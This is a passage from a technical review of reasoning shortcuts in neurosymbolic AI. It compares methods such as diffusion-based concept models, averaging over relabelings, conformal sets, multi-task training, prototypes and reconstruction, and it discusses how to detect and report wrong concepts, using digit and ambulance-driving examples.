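*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, a 2024 paper by the same group, proved that the usual losses push models that assume independence towards overconfidence. Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) replied in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* that this bias comes from applying the method incorrectly, rather than from the independence assumption. The 2024 analysis used what they call a "truncated" loss, which includes only examples that satisfy the rule.

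They tested this on the traffic-light task described earlier, in which a handwritten 1 means a light is on and at most one of the two lights may be on. Two independent networks, one for each light, learned to read the digits almost perfectly when the training data included violations of this rule. Without the violations, the same model classified both lights as off for every image, even when both were on.

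A joint model, which processes both images together, did worse even with the full data. This suggests that independence helps learning. In the joint model, one of the three permitted combinations ended up with most of the probability for every permitted image. Faronius and Dos Martires explain this with an earlier theorem by Zombori and colleagues, which shows that in a simple network, whichever acceptable answer starts with more probability becomes more likely relative to the others during training.

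They also argue that independence doesn't limit what a model can express, because a program can combine independent random choices into dependent concepts. In the XOR task, suppose the networks read the bits as 0 and 1 with certainty, and the program then flips both bits if a fair coin lands heads. The bits end up as (0, 1) half the time and (1, 0) the other half, so the label is always right.

van Krieken and colleagues answer that the traffic-light task has no shortcut for a network that reads each digit separately, so it can't show whether independent models are aware of shortcuts. In their own XOR experiment, described earlier, such models committed to one reading with almost complete confidence. They accept the point about programs but note that somebody has to add the extra random choice, and that benchmarks with fixed programs don't include it.

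The two positions are therefore largely compatible. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) calls independence a modeling choice and restricts the negative results to models that make it. Both sides agree that a more expressive model isn't enough, since a joint model trained in the usual way also tends to converge on one answer. The practical question is how to design and train a model that retains several possible readings.

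### Revealing concepts one at a time

van Krieken and colleagues do this with a diffusion model, which produces its output by starting from something uninformative and improving it in steps. Here all concepts start out hidden, and the network reveals some of them at each step, taking into account the image and the concepts already revealed. Within a step, it treats the concepts as independent. In XOR, it can reveal the first bit as 0 or 1 with equal probability and then always choose the opposite value for the second. Repeated runs give (0, 1) and (1, 0) equally often.

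The training loss has three parts. The first rewards the network for restoring hidden concepts in combinations it sampled itself, since the true combinations are unknown. The second rewards concepts that lead to the correct label, and the third rewards variety among the sampled combinations. To predict a label, the model samples many combinations, applies the rule to each and takes the most frequent result.

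The table gives averages over ten runs, in percent. The label and concept columns show accuracy for the digit tasks and F1 for BDD-OIA.

| Task | Model | Labels | Concepts | Concept ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | DeepProbLog | 98.2 | 42.8 | 69.4 |
| MNIST-Half | BEARS | 99.2 | 43.3 | 36.8 |
| MNIST-Half | diffusion | 99.1 | 71.2 | 4.6 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | 70.8 | 0.4 | 81.0 |
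| MNIST-EvenOdd | BEARS | 92.0 | 0.5 | 28.8 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | diffusion | 98.3 | 20.3 | 2.6 |
| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 63.7 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
| BDD-OIA | BEARS | 60.8 | 19.3 | 16.0 |
| BDD-OIA | diffusion | 61.7 | 18.5 | 18.9 |

On the digit tasks, the diffusion model had by far the best-calibrated concepts. On MNIST-EvenOdd it read only a fifth of the digits correctly, but its ECE was 2.6%, so its average confidence must also have been about 20%. It also read more digits correctly than the other models. The labels don't favor the correct reading, so awareness alone doesn't guarantee this gain.

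These results depend on how the model rewards variety. The digit rows show a version that measures variety among combinations consistent with the label. A second version, which ignores the label when measuring variety, read more digits correctly on MNIST-Half (79.4%), but its concept ECE was 37.9%, no better than that of BEARS. The BDD-OIA row shows this second version, the only one with results on that dataset. It did about as well as BEARS there, and both had slightly lower label scores than DeepProbLog.

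A model can also report that its concepts are uncertain and still fail on new data. On digit pairs missing from the training data, the diffusion model predicted 28.3% of the sums correctly for MNIST-Half and almost none for MNIST-EvenOdd.

### Averaging over the possible namings

If the goal is an even spread over the confusion set, a developer may be able to compute it without any special training. In June 2026, Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf proposed averaging a trained model's output over all reversible relabelings of the concepts that leave the label unchanged. With |G| such relabelings g, the new probability of a combination c is

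(1 ÷ |G|) × Σ p(g⁻¹(c) | x)

XOR with one shared network has two relabelings, one that changes nothing and one that inverts both bits. If the network is certain of (1, 0), the average gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) a probability of 50% each, as the coin in the program did. The label probabilities don't change, because each relabeling only moves probability between combinations with the same label.

They tested the method on single digits from 0 to 5. One label stood for 0, another for 1 or 2, and a third for 3, 4 or 5, so there were 1 × 2 × 6 = 12 relabelings. The table compares methods by their ECE on the digits that the labels don't determine.

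| Method | Networks | Training epochs | Label accuracy | ECE, digits 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 1 | 4 | 99.6% | 58.8% |
| averaging | 1 | 4 | 99.6% | 1.3% |
| training towards an even spread | 1 | 4 | 99.5% | 5.4% |
| diffusion | 1 | 4 | 99.3% | 4.9% |
| diffusion | 1 | 40 | 99.7% | 2.1% |
| BEARS | 5 | 20 | 99.7% | 10.2% |

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf acknowledge that the comparison favors averaging, because they gave that method the correct relabelings, while BEARS and the diffusion model had to learn the alternatives during training.

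Averaging also discards information. In this task, it splits each label's probability equally among the digits that share that label. This erases anything the network had learned about the difference between a 1 and a 2, even if it could read both correctly. A developer should therefore keep the original network, because a few concept labels might be enough to repair it by renaming its outputs.

### An even spread is not a frequency

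All these methods are meant to produce "calibrated" concepts, but the literature uses the word in two senses. Marconato and colleagues use it to mean low confidence in concepts that shortcuts affect. Ordinarily, it means that probabilities match observed frequencies. In that sense, spreading probability evenly over the confusion set is calibrated only if the combinations behind each label are equally common, as shown earlier.

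Suppose 90% of the images labeled "stop" show only a red light, 5% show only a pedestrian and 5% show both. The table compares the even spread with the faulty extractor that always reports "red light only" for these images.

| | Pedestrian | Red light |
|---|---|---|
| Actual frequency | 10% | 95% |
| Even spread | 67% | 67% |
| Always "red light only" | 0% | 100% |

The even spread is off by 57 percentage points for pedestrians and 28 for red lights, while the faulty extractor is off by 10 and 5, so a developer who compared concept ECEs would prefer the faulty extractor. Log loss reverses the ranking. The even spread has a loss of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 on every image, whereas the faulty extractor's average loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to combinations that occur.

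Training on labels alone can't solve this problem. The driving rule treats pedestrians and red lights alike, so swapping their names would leave the training data unchanged. But the swap would raise the frequency of "pedestrian" among these images from 10% to 95%. The average probability that a calibrated extractor assigns to a concept must equal that concept's actual frequency, so no extractor can be calibrated under both namings. No method can therefore guarantee the first BEARS requirement, in the ordinary sense of calibration, without breaking the third, which rules out expensive annotations. The even spread is a reasonable way to express ignorance about the names, but it doesn't estimate how often pedestrians appear.

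This difference doesn't show up in the benchmarks because their digits are about equally common. The scoring can also hide it, because Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf count a tie among k digits as 1/k correct. If a model gives 1 and 2 a probability of 50% each, it gets half a point for every image of either digit. That matches its confidence exactly, so its ECE would be 0 even if 99% of those images showed a 1. They state that their formula is exact only if the relabelings are genuine symmetries of the task, and that the correct probabilities may be uneven if the data contain evidence for one reading.

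Two of their other experiments show that a model can have a low concept ECE despite a serious fault. In the first, they deliberately used the wrong relabelings, treating 0 as interchangeable with 1 and 2. The ECE on digits 1 to 5 fell slightly, from 1.3% to 0.9%, but accuracy on the digit 0 dropped from 99.7% to 37.3%. In the second, they trained an independent model towards an even spread on an XOR task based on whether digits were odd or even. It learned nothing and gave every concept a probability of 50%, yet its concept ECE was 1.6%, close to the 1.3% they got by averaging a model that had learned the task. Both faults showed up in label accuracy. It fell to 83.5% with the wrong relabelings, and it was 50.1% for the independent model, compared with 97.0% for the averaged model.

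### Sets that usually contain the right concepts

Once somebody has labeled the concepts in a sample of images, a developer can make a statement about frequencies that holds however poor the extractor is. The technique, conformal prediction, replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers. For one concept and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. Take 100 images with known concept values that the model hasn't trained on.
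2. Score each image by the negative logarithm of the probability that the extractor gives to the true value. A higher score means a worse prediction.
3. Use the 91st smallest score as the threshold.
4. For a new image, include every value whose score would not exceed the threshold.

The set then contains the true value with at least 90% probability. If an extractor confidently inverts a bit, it gives the true values very low probabilities, which raises the threshold until the set includes both 0 and 1.

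The guarantee requires true concept labels for the sample. The sample and the new images must also be exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same source and their order doesn't matter, so the guarantee could fail on photographs from a different city. It also holds only on average over all images, so the sets could miss every lone pedestrian if such scenes are rare enough.

With several concepts, the developer can build a set for each one and take all combinations. The simplest way to keep the total error below 10% is to divide the 10% evenly among the concepts. With 21 concepts, each set must then miss the truth less than 0.5% of the time, which requires larger sets.

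Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026) present a method called COCOCO in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*. It builds a set of labels and a set of concept combinations, then uses the label map to shrink both. It removes every combination that doesn't lead to a label in the first set, and every label that no combination in the second set supports. One pass is enough to make the two sets consistent.

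If both sets have a target of 90%, the revised sets are guaranteed to contain the truth at least 80% of the time, because either original set may have been wrong. This guarantee also requires the rule to connect the true concepts to the true label correctly. In RIVAL-10, a photograph dataset in which some classes share the same attributes, the rule recovers the correct label only 80% of the time. The guarantee for the labels therefore falls to 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 62%, although the measured coverage was 89%.

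The table shows the average number of concept combinations in the set and how often the set contained the true combination. The extractors were trained on concept annotations for every dataset except MNIST-EvenOdd.

| Dataset | Size before revision | Size after | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 5.3 | 2.9 | 91% | 83% |
| RIVAL-10 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 92% | 84% |
| Restaurant reviews | 75.1 | 53.5 | 90% | 83% |
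| MNIST-EvenOdd | 100 | 12.1 | 100% | 90% |

A variant lets the user limit the size of the sets and reports the expected coverage. For chest X-rays, with limits of two diagnoses and five combinations of symptoms, the sets contained the true diagnosis 91% of the time and the true symptoms 89% of the time.

Like calibration, coverage can be high even when an extractor has learned nothing useful. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the original concept set contained all 100 digit pairs, so it always included the true one. The revision reduced the set to about 12 pairs, but this reduction came entirely from the predicted labels and the rules of addition, because the original set excluded nothing.

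## What evidence can tell right concepts from wrong ones?

Wrong concepts don't matter to a developer who only wants correct labels on familiar kinds of data. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues add that the predictions still obey the rule, because most neuro-symbolic models apply it to whatever concepts the extractor outputs. Wrong concepts cause harm when someone uses them for anything other than predicting those labels.

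### Where wrong concepts do damage

The earlier ambulance example comes from the 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues. In an emergency, the ambulance may pass a red light but must still stop for pedestrians. The table uses the same scene frequencies as before and shows the faulty extractor that reports every pedestrian as a red light.

| What is in the scene | Share of images | What the extractor outputs | Ambulance's decision | Correct decision |
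|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 40% | neither | go | go |
| pedestrian only | 15% | red light only | go | stop |
| red light only | 30% | red light only | go | go |
| both | 15% | red light only | go | stop |

This extractor never made a wrong decision under the ordinary rule. Under the emergency rule, it sends the ambulance towards every pedestrian.

Formal verification might not catch the fault. Suppose an engineer uses a program to prove that the ambulance always stops when there is a pedestrian. The program can only check that the ambulance stops whenever the learned concept named "pedestrian" is on. Since the extractor never switches that concept on, no counterexample exists, and the proof succeeds.

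The fault can also spread to new concepts. According to the overview, if engineers continue training the model with a rule about stop signs, it may learn to treat stop signs and red lights as the same thing.

### A second task with a different rule

The emergency rule is also a useful test. The faulty model predicts "go" with complete confidence for every image but is right for only 70% of them, so its label ECE rises from 0 under the ordinary rule to 30%. For this test, the developer needs only the correct emergency decision for each image, not concept annotations.

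Calibration is now informative because the new rule separates pedestrians from red lights, but it tests only the concepts that affect the rule's labels. An extractor could recognize every pedestrian and also report a red light whenever a pedestrian is present. It would make the right decision under both rules, even though its red-light concept would be wrong whenever a pedestrian appears without a red light.

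Developers can also train on several tasks at once. Marconato and colleagues prove that a deterministic extractor fits all the tasks if and only if it fits a single task that combines their rules. The combined label is the list of the separate labels, so the earlier method of counting shortcuts still works.

If an extractor sees two bits together and can learn any function, the XOR task alone leaves 15 shortcuts. A second task, AND, has the label 1 only when both bits are 1.

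| True bits | XOR | AND | First bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With both tasks, only 01 and 10 still share a combined label. The extractor can map each to either one, so 2² = 4 remappings fit the labels. Three of these are shortcuts: swapping 01 and 10, reading both as 01, and reading both as 10. Adding a third task whose label is the first bit gives every combination its own combined label, so no shortcuts remain.

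| Tasks | Remappings that fit | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | 16 | 15 |
| AND | 27 | 26 |
| XOR and AND | 4 | 3 |
| AND and first bit | 4 | 3 |
| XOR and first bit | 1 | 0 |
| all three | 1 | 0 |

AND is unnecessary here, since XOR and the first bit already determine the second bit. But for a single network that reads each bit separately, AND is enough on its own, because it is the rule from Traffic Lights MNIST with the labels reversed.

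The next table gives the label ECE of four extractors trained only on XOR and tested on each task, with all four pairs equally common. The last extractor assigns a 50% probability to the true pair and 50% to its inverse.

| Extractor | XOR | AND | First bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| inverts both bits | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| swaps the two bits | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| undecided between the pair and its inverse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

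The AND task exposes the inversion but not the swap. ECE doesn't expose the undecided extractor on any of the three tasks, because the extractor's stated probabilities match the frequencies on each one. Its Brier scores do expose it, at 0.125 on AND and 0.25 on the first bit, compared with 0 for the correct extractor.

### How much a further task helps

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained models on the sums and products of a small set of digit pairs. For all three methods tested, the concept F1 was 0.00 when models were trained on sums alone, between 0.38 and 0.78 on products alone, and between 0.98 and 1.00 on both. Of the models trained on sums alone, only those using semantic loss predicted the sums well, with a label F1 of 0.995, so they are the clearest case of a shortcut that adding the second task removed.

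Some pairs of tasks are much better than others at telling right concepts from wrong ones. The earlier training set with only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 allowed 60 readings of the four digits. Further labels for the same two examples reduce that number.

| Labels for each pair | Readings that fit | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| sum | 60 | 59 |
| sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 | 14 |
| sum and product | 4 | 3 |
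| all three | 1 | 0 |

The sum and product of two digits stay the same when the digits trade places. The network can still read 4 as 5 and 5 as 4, or do the same with 2 and 3, so the overview is wrong to state that the sum and product together leave only the intended reading. Asking which digit is larger settles the order.

Every further task needs its own labels, and developers may not find a natural task that separates the concepts they care about. Known facts about the concepts can sometimes replace the extra task. For example, developers might add the rule that a traffic light is never red and green at once. In a scene with a green light and a pedestrian, a model that correctly reports the green light then can't report the pedestrian as a red light. An unrestricted extractor could still do so by not reporting the green light, since the label would remain "stop".

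Song and Hoehndorf add such rules as preferences, which make a violation less probable without forbidding it. In digit addition, the rule about the order of the two digits mattered most. Removing it from the full set of rules lowered concept F1 from 0.50 to 0.26. On the six-concept version of BDD-OIA, traffic rules raised concept F1 only from 0.33 to 0.36, while label accuracy stayed at about 77%.

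Concept ECE would have been a poor guide to which model had the better concepts on the driving task. A three-member BEARS ensemble, whose members are trained to disagree, had a concept ECE of 18% and a concept F1 of 0.29. The model with traffic rules had a better F1 but a worse ECE, at 35%. Rules can also do harm, as when Song and Hoehndorf deliberately added one that favored a shortcut and the model's concepts shifted towards that shortcut.

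### Labels for some of the concepts

The most direct evidence comes from comparing the model's concept predictions with labels on images it was not trained on. A confusion matrix, which counts how often the model predicts each value for each true value, shows which concepts it has swapped or merged.

Such a test can require fairly few images. If an extractor misreads one image in twenty, 59 randomly chosen images have a 95% chance of including at least one misreading. If it misreads one in a thousand, the same chance requires about 3,000 images. Developers worried about a rare scene should therefore look for examples of it instead of relying on a random sample.

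Training the extractor on concept labels usually takes more labels. In the XOR example, labeling the first bit in every image amounts to adding the first-bit task, so it removes all 15 shortcuts. If annotators label that bit only in images that show 00 or 01, an unrestricted extractor can read those images correctly but still read 10 as 01, 11 as 00, or both, which leaves 3 shortcuts. According to the overview, annotators would have to cover every combination of concepts in the worst case. A network that reads each bit separately avoids this problem because what it learns about a bit in one pair carries over to the others.

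Models don't always learn from the labels they get, either. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the addition task with only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, Marconato and colleagues tried adding three things to training, separately and together: concept labels for the digits 4 and 9, a reconstruction loss (which rewards the model for rebuilding the image), and a term that rewards variety in the predicted digits. The table gives the concept F1.

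| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| concept labels | 0.001 | 0.215 | 0.002 |
| reconstruction | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| variety | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.539 |
| concept labels and variety | 0.880 | 0.415 | 0.986 |
| all three | 0.962 | 0.472 | 0.985 |

The score is an average over the ten digits, so a model that had learned just 4 and 9 would have scored well above 0.001. With concept labels alone, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks evidently got even those two digits wrong. Training with concept labels is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the right concepts until someone tests it.

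On BDD-OIA, training on both labels and concept annotations raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 0.39 to 0.61 and lowered its label F1 from 0.71 to 0.68. The variety term alone, without concept annotations, raised concept F1 to 0.48 and label F1 slightly.

### One labeled example per concept

Andolfi and Giunchiglia's prototypes, described earlier, make better use of a few labels. With these prototypes and one labeled image per concept value, DeepProbLog reached a concept F1 of 0.96 on MNIST-EvenOdd and 0.94 on the Kandinsky patterns.

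The labeled images alone don't explain the gain on digits. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia pretrained an ordinary extractor on them, along with more than 150 altered copies, its concept F1 reached only 0.55. Training on the sums can then pull such an extractor away from what it learned in pretraining, whereas with prototypes, the distances to the labeled examples influence every update. On the Kandinsky patterns, which contain only simple shapes and colors, pretraining reached 0.91, almost as high as prototypes.

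Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that one label per concept value leaves no more deterministic shortcuts than labeling every image would, provided that images with the same value cluster together, as the method requires.

The gain was much smaller on BDD-OIA. With 126 annotated images, prototypes raised concept F1 only from 0.08 to 0.16, and the results varied widely between runs. The extractor did merge far fewer concept combinations, and its concept collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35. Missing examples also lowered concept F1. On the Kandinsky patterns, DeepProbLog's score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no labeled image and to 0.42 when two had none.

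A follow-up from September 2026, *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, removes the need to design a separate loss for each task. Before training, the method stores concept combinations that satisfy the rule. For each image, it selects combinations that fit the label, gives more weight to those that resemble the prototypes, and trains the extractor to match them. The table compares it with the earlier prototype method, again with one labeled example per concept value.

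| Task | Concept accuracy, earlier method | Concept accuracy, follow-up | Label accuracy, earlier method | Label accuracy, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd, unseen pairs | 85.4% | 96.4% | 73.8% | 93.0% |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku boards | 98.8% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 89.8% |
| Kandinsky patterns | 91.5% | 90.3% | 83.8% | 81.6% |

The follow-up did better only on the digits, where its results also varied less between runs. On the other two tasks, its main advantage was faster training. A similar search without prototypes identified only 27% of the digits correctly on MNIST-EvenOdd, so searching through combinations that fit the label doesn't help much without information about what each digit looks like. The researchers have not yet tried the method on BDD-OIA.

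### Rebuilding the input

Reconstruction needs no labels. A second network, the decoder, has to rebuild the image from the concepts and some extra variables for style, such as the slant of the handwriting. If the extractor reads both 4 and 6 as 4, the decoder lacks the information needed to draw the right digit.

In theory, perfect reconstruction rules out every remapping that merges two combinations. This reduces the 16 remappings for XOR to 4 and the 27 for the driving rule to 3! = 6. One remapping in each case is correct, so 3 and 5 shortcuts remain. Perfect reconstruction doesn't rule out wrong names, because a decoder can learn to draw a pedestrian whenever the red-light concept is on. Low reconstruction error therefore shows at most that the concepts retain the information in the image. A few labels might then be enough to correct the names.

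Even that requires the style variables not to reveal the digit. If they do, the decoder can draw the right digit even when the extractor merges several digits into one concept. This might explain why Andolfi and Giunchiglia found that models trained with reconstruction on MNIST-EvenOdd still used only about 30% of the available concept values. Reconstruction is also harder for real scenes. According to the overview, reconstructing a pedestrian in a dashcam image may require object outlines that separate the person from the background.

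### New combinations and repeated training

Some shortcuts work only because the training data leave out certain combinations. For example, a digit reader trained only on the sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 could learn to read 4 as 5, 5 as 4, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1, and still get both sums right. Ordinary labels on the missing combinations can expose such shortcuts, but whether they do depends on which combinations are chosen.

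| Test pair | What the model reads | Predicted sum | Correct sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 2 | 5 + 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 + 5 | 4 + 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 + 3 | 5 + 4 | 9 | 7 |
| 5 + 2 | 4 + 1 | 5 | 7 |

The model reads 4 and 3 one too high and 5 and 2 one too low, so the errors cancel in the first two tests and add up in the others. Testing it on 5 + 5 and 5 + 3 would rule out every wrong reading. The result for 5 + 5 shows how the model reads 5, and the training data then determines how it reads 4. Once its reading of 5 is known, the result for 5 + 3 shows how it reads 3, and therefore 2.

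No new combination can expose a shortcut that satisfies the rule everywhere, such as inverting both bits in XOR.

Training the same model several times can reveal some of these cases. If two models predict the labels equally well but disagree about the concepts, at least one has the wrong concepts. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the runs can learn the same wrong concepts. If each XOR run has a 50% chance of learning the inversion, five runs will all agree one time in 16, and in half of those cases they will all be wrong. The extractor swap described earlier has the same weakness.

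### Counting shortcuts before training

Developers can look for possible shortcuts before training a model. The countrss program represents each remapping as a table of zeros and ones that records which true value becomes which learned value. It builds a logical formula that is true only for tables that give the correct label on every combination in the data, and counts the tables that satisfy it. For larger tasks, it estimates the count with a statistical guarantee.

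A developer who only needs to know whether any shortcut exists can use the solver from *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*. If the solver finds an alternative to the intended mapping, the developer can see which concepts the task does not distinguish.

The solver can also suggest repairs. It adds a constraint that rules out an alternative mapping, then searches again until none is left. This takes at most one round per shortcut. In the earlier example with four groups of images and eight valid mappings, labeling the second group as a 1 leaves two mappings. (The paper gives four, which is the number when two groups may share a value.) Labeling the first group as a 0 then leaves only the intended one. Takemura and colleagues prove that, in favorable cases, the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of mappings. In the worst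 case, a developer may have to label every group on which the mappings disagree. Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every task.

These tools don't need concept labels, but they need a correct written rule and an accurate list of the combinations in the data. They also rely on assumptions about the extractor. countrss assumes that the extractor handles each concept separately, so a count of zero is weak evidence about a network that takes the whole image as input.

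### What to report besides ECE

The table shows what a useful report could include about the faulty driving model and a correct one, using the scene frequencies from the ambulance example.

| Measure | Faulty model | Correct model |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy, ordinary rule | 100% | 100% |
| Label ECE, ordinary rule | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcuts open to an unrestricted extractor | 26 | 26 |
| Share of pedestrians detected | 0% | 100% |
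| Share of reported red lights that are real | 75% | 100% |
| Brier score for "pedestrian" (always saying 30% scores 0.21) | 0.30 | 0 |
| Concept combinations used | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Accuracy under the emergency rule | 70% | 100% |

The first three rows are the same for both models. The shortcut count shows that the labels aren't enough to distinguish the models, and the remaining rows show which one has the fault.

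Readers also need some facts about how the developers obtained these figures:

- **Rule and data:** whether people wrote the label map or the model learned it, and which concept combinations the training data contain.
- **Extractor:** whether it sees the whole input or one object at a time, since the shortcut count depends on this.
- **Concept labels:** which concepts have them, whether people or another model supplied them, and whether the test labels were separate from the training labels.
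- **Training runs:** the result of each run, since an average can hide complete failures.
- **Choice of settings:** whether the developers chose them by label performance, which can favor a model with worse concepts.

The report should also name the untested concepts. If the only further test was the emergency rule, for example, the report can describe "pedestrian" as supported but should list "red light" as untested.
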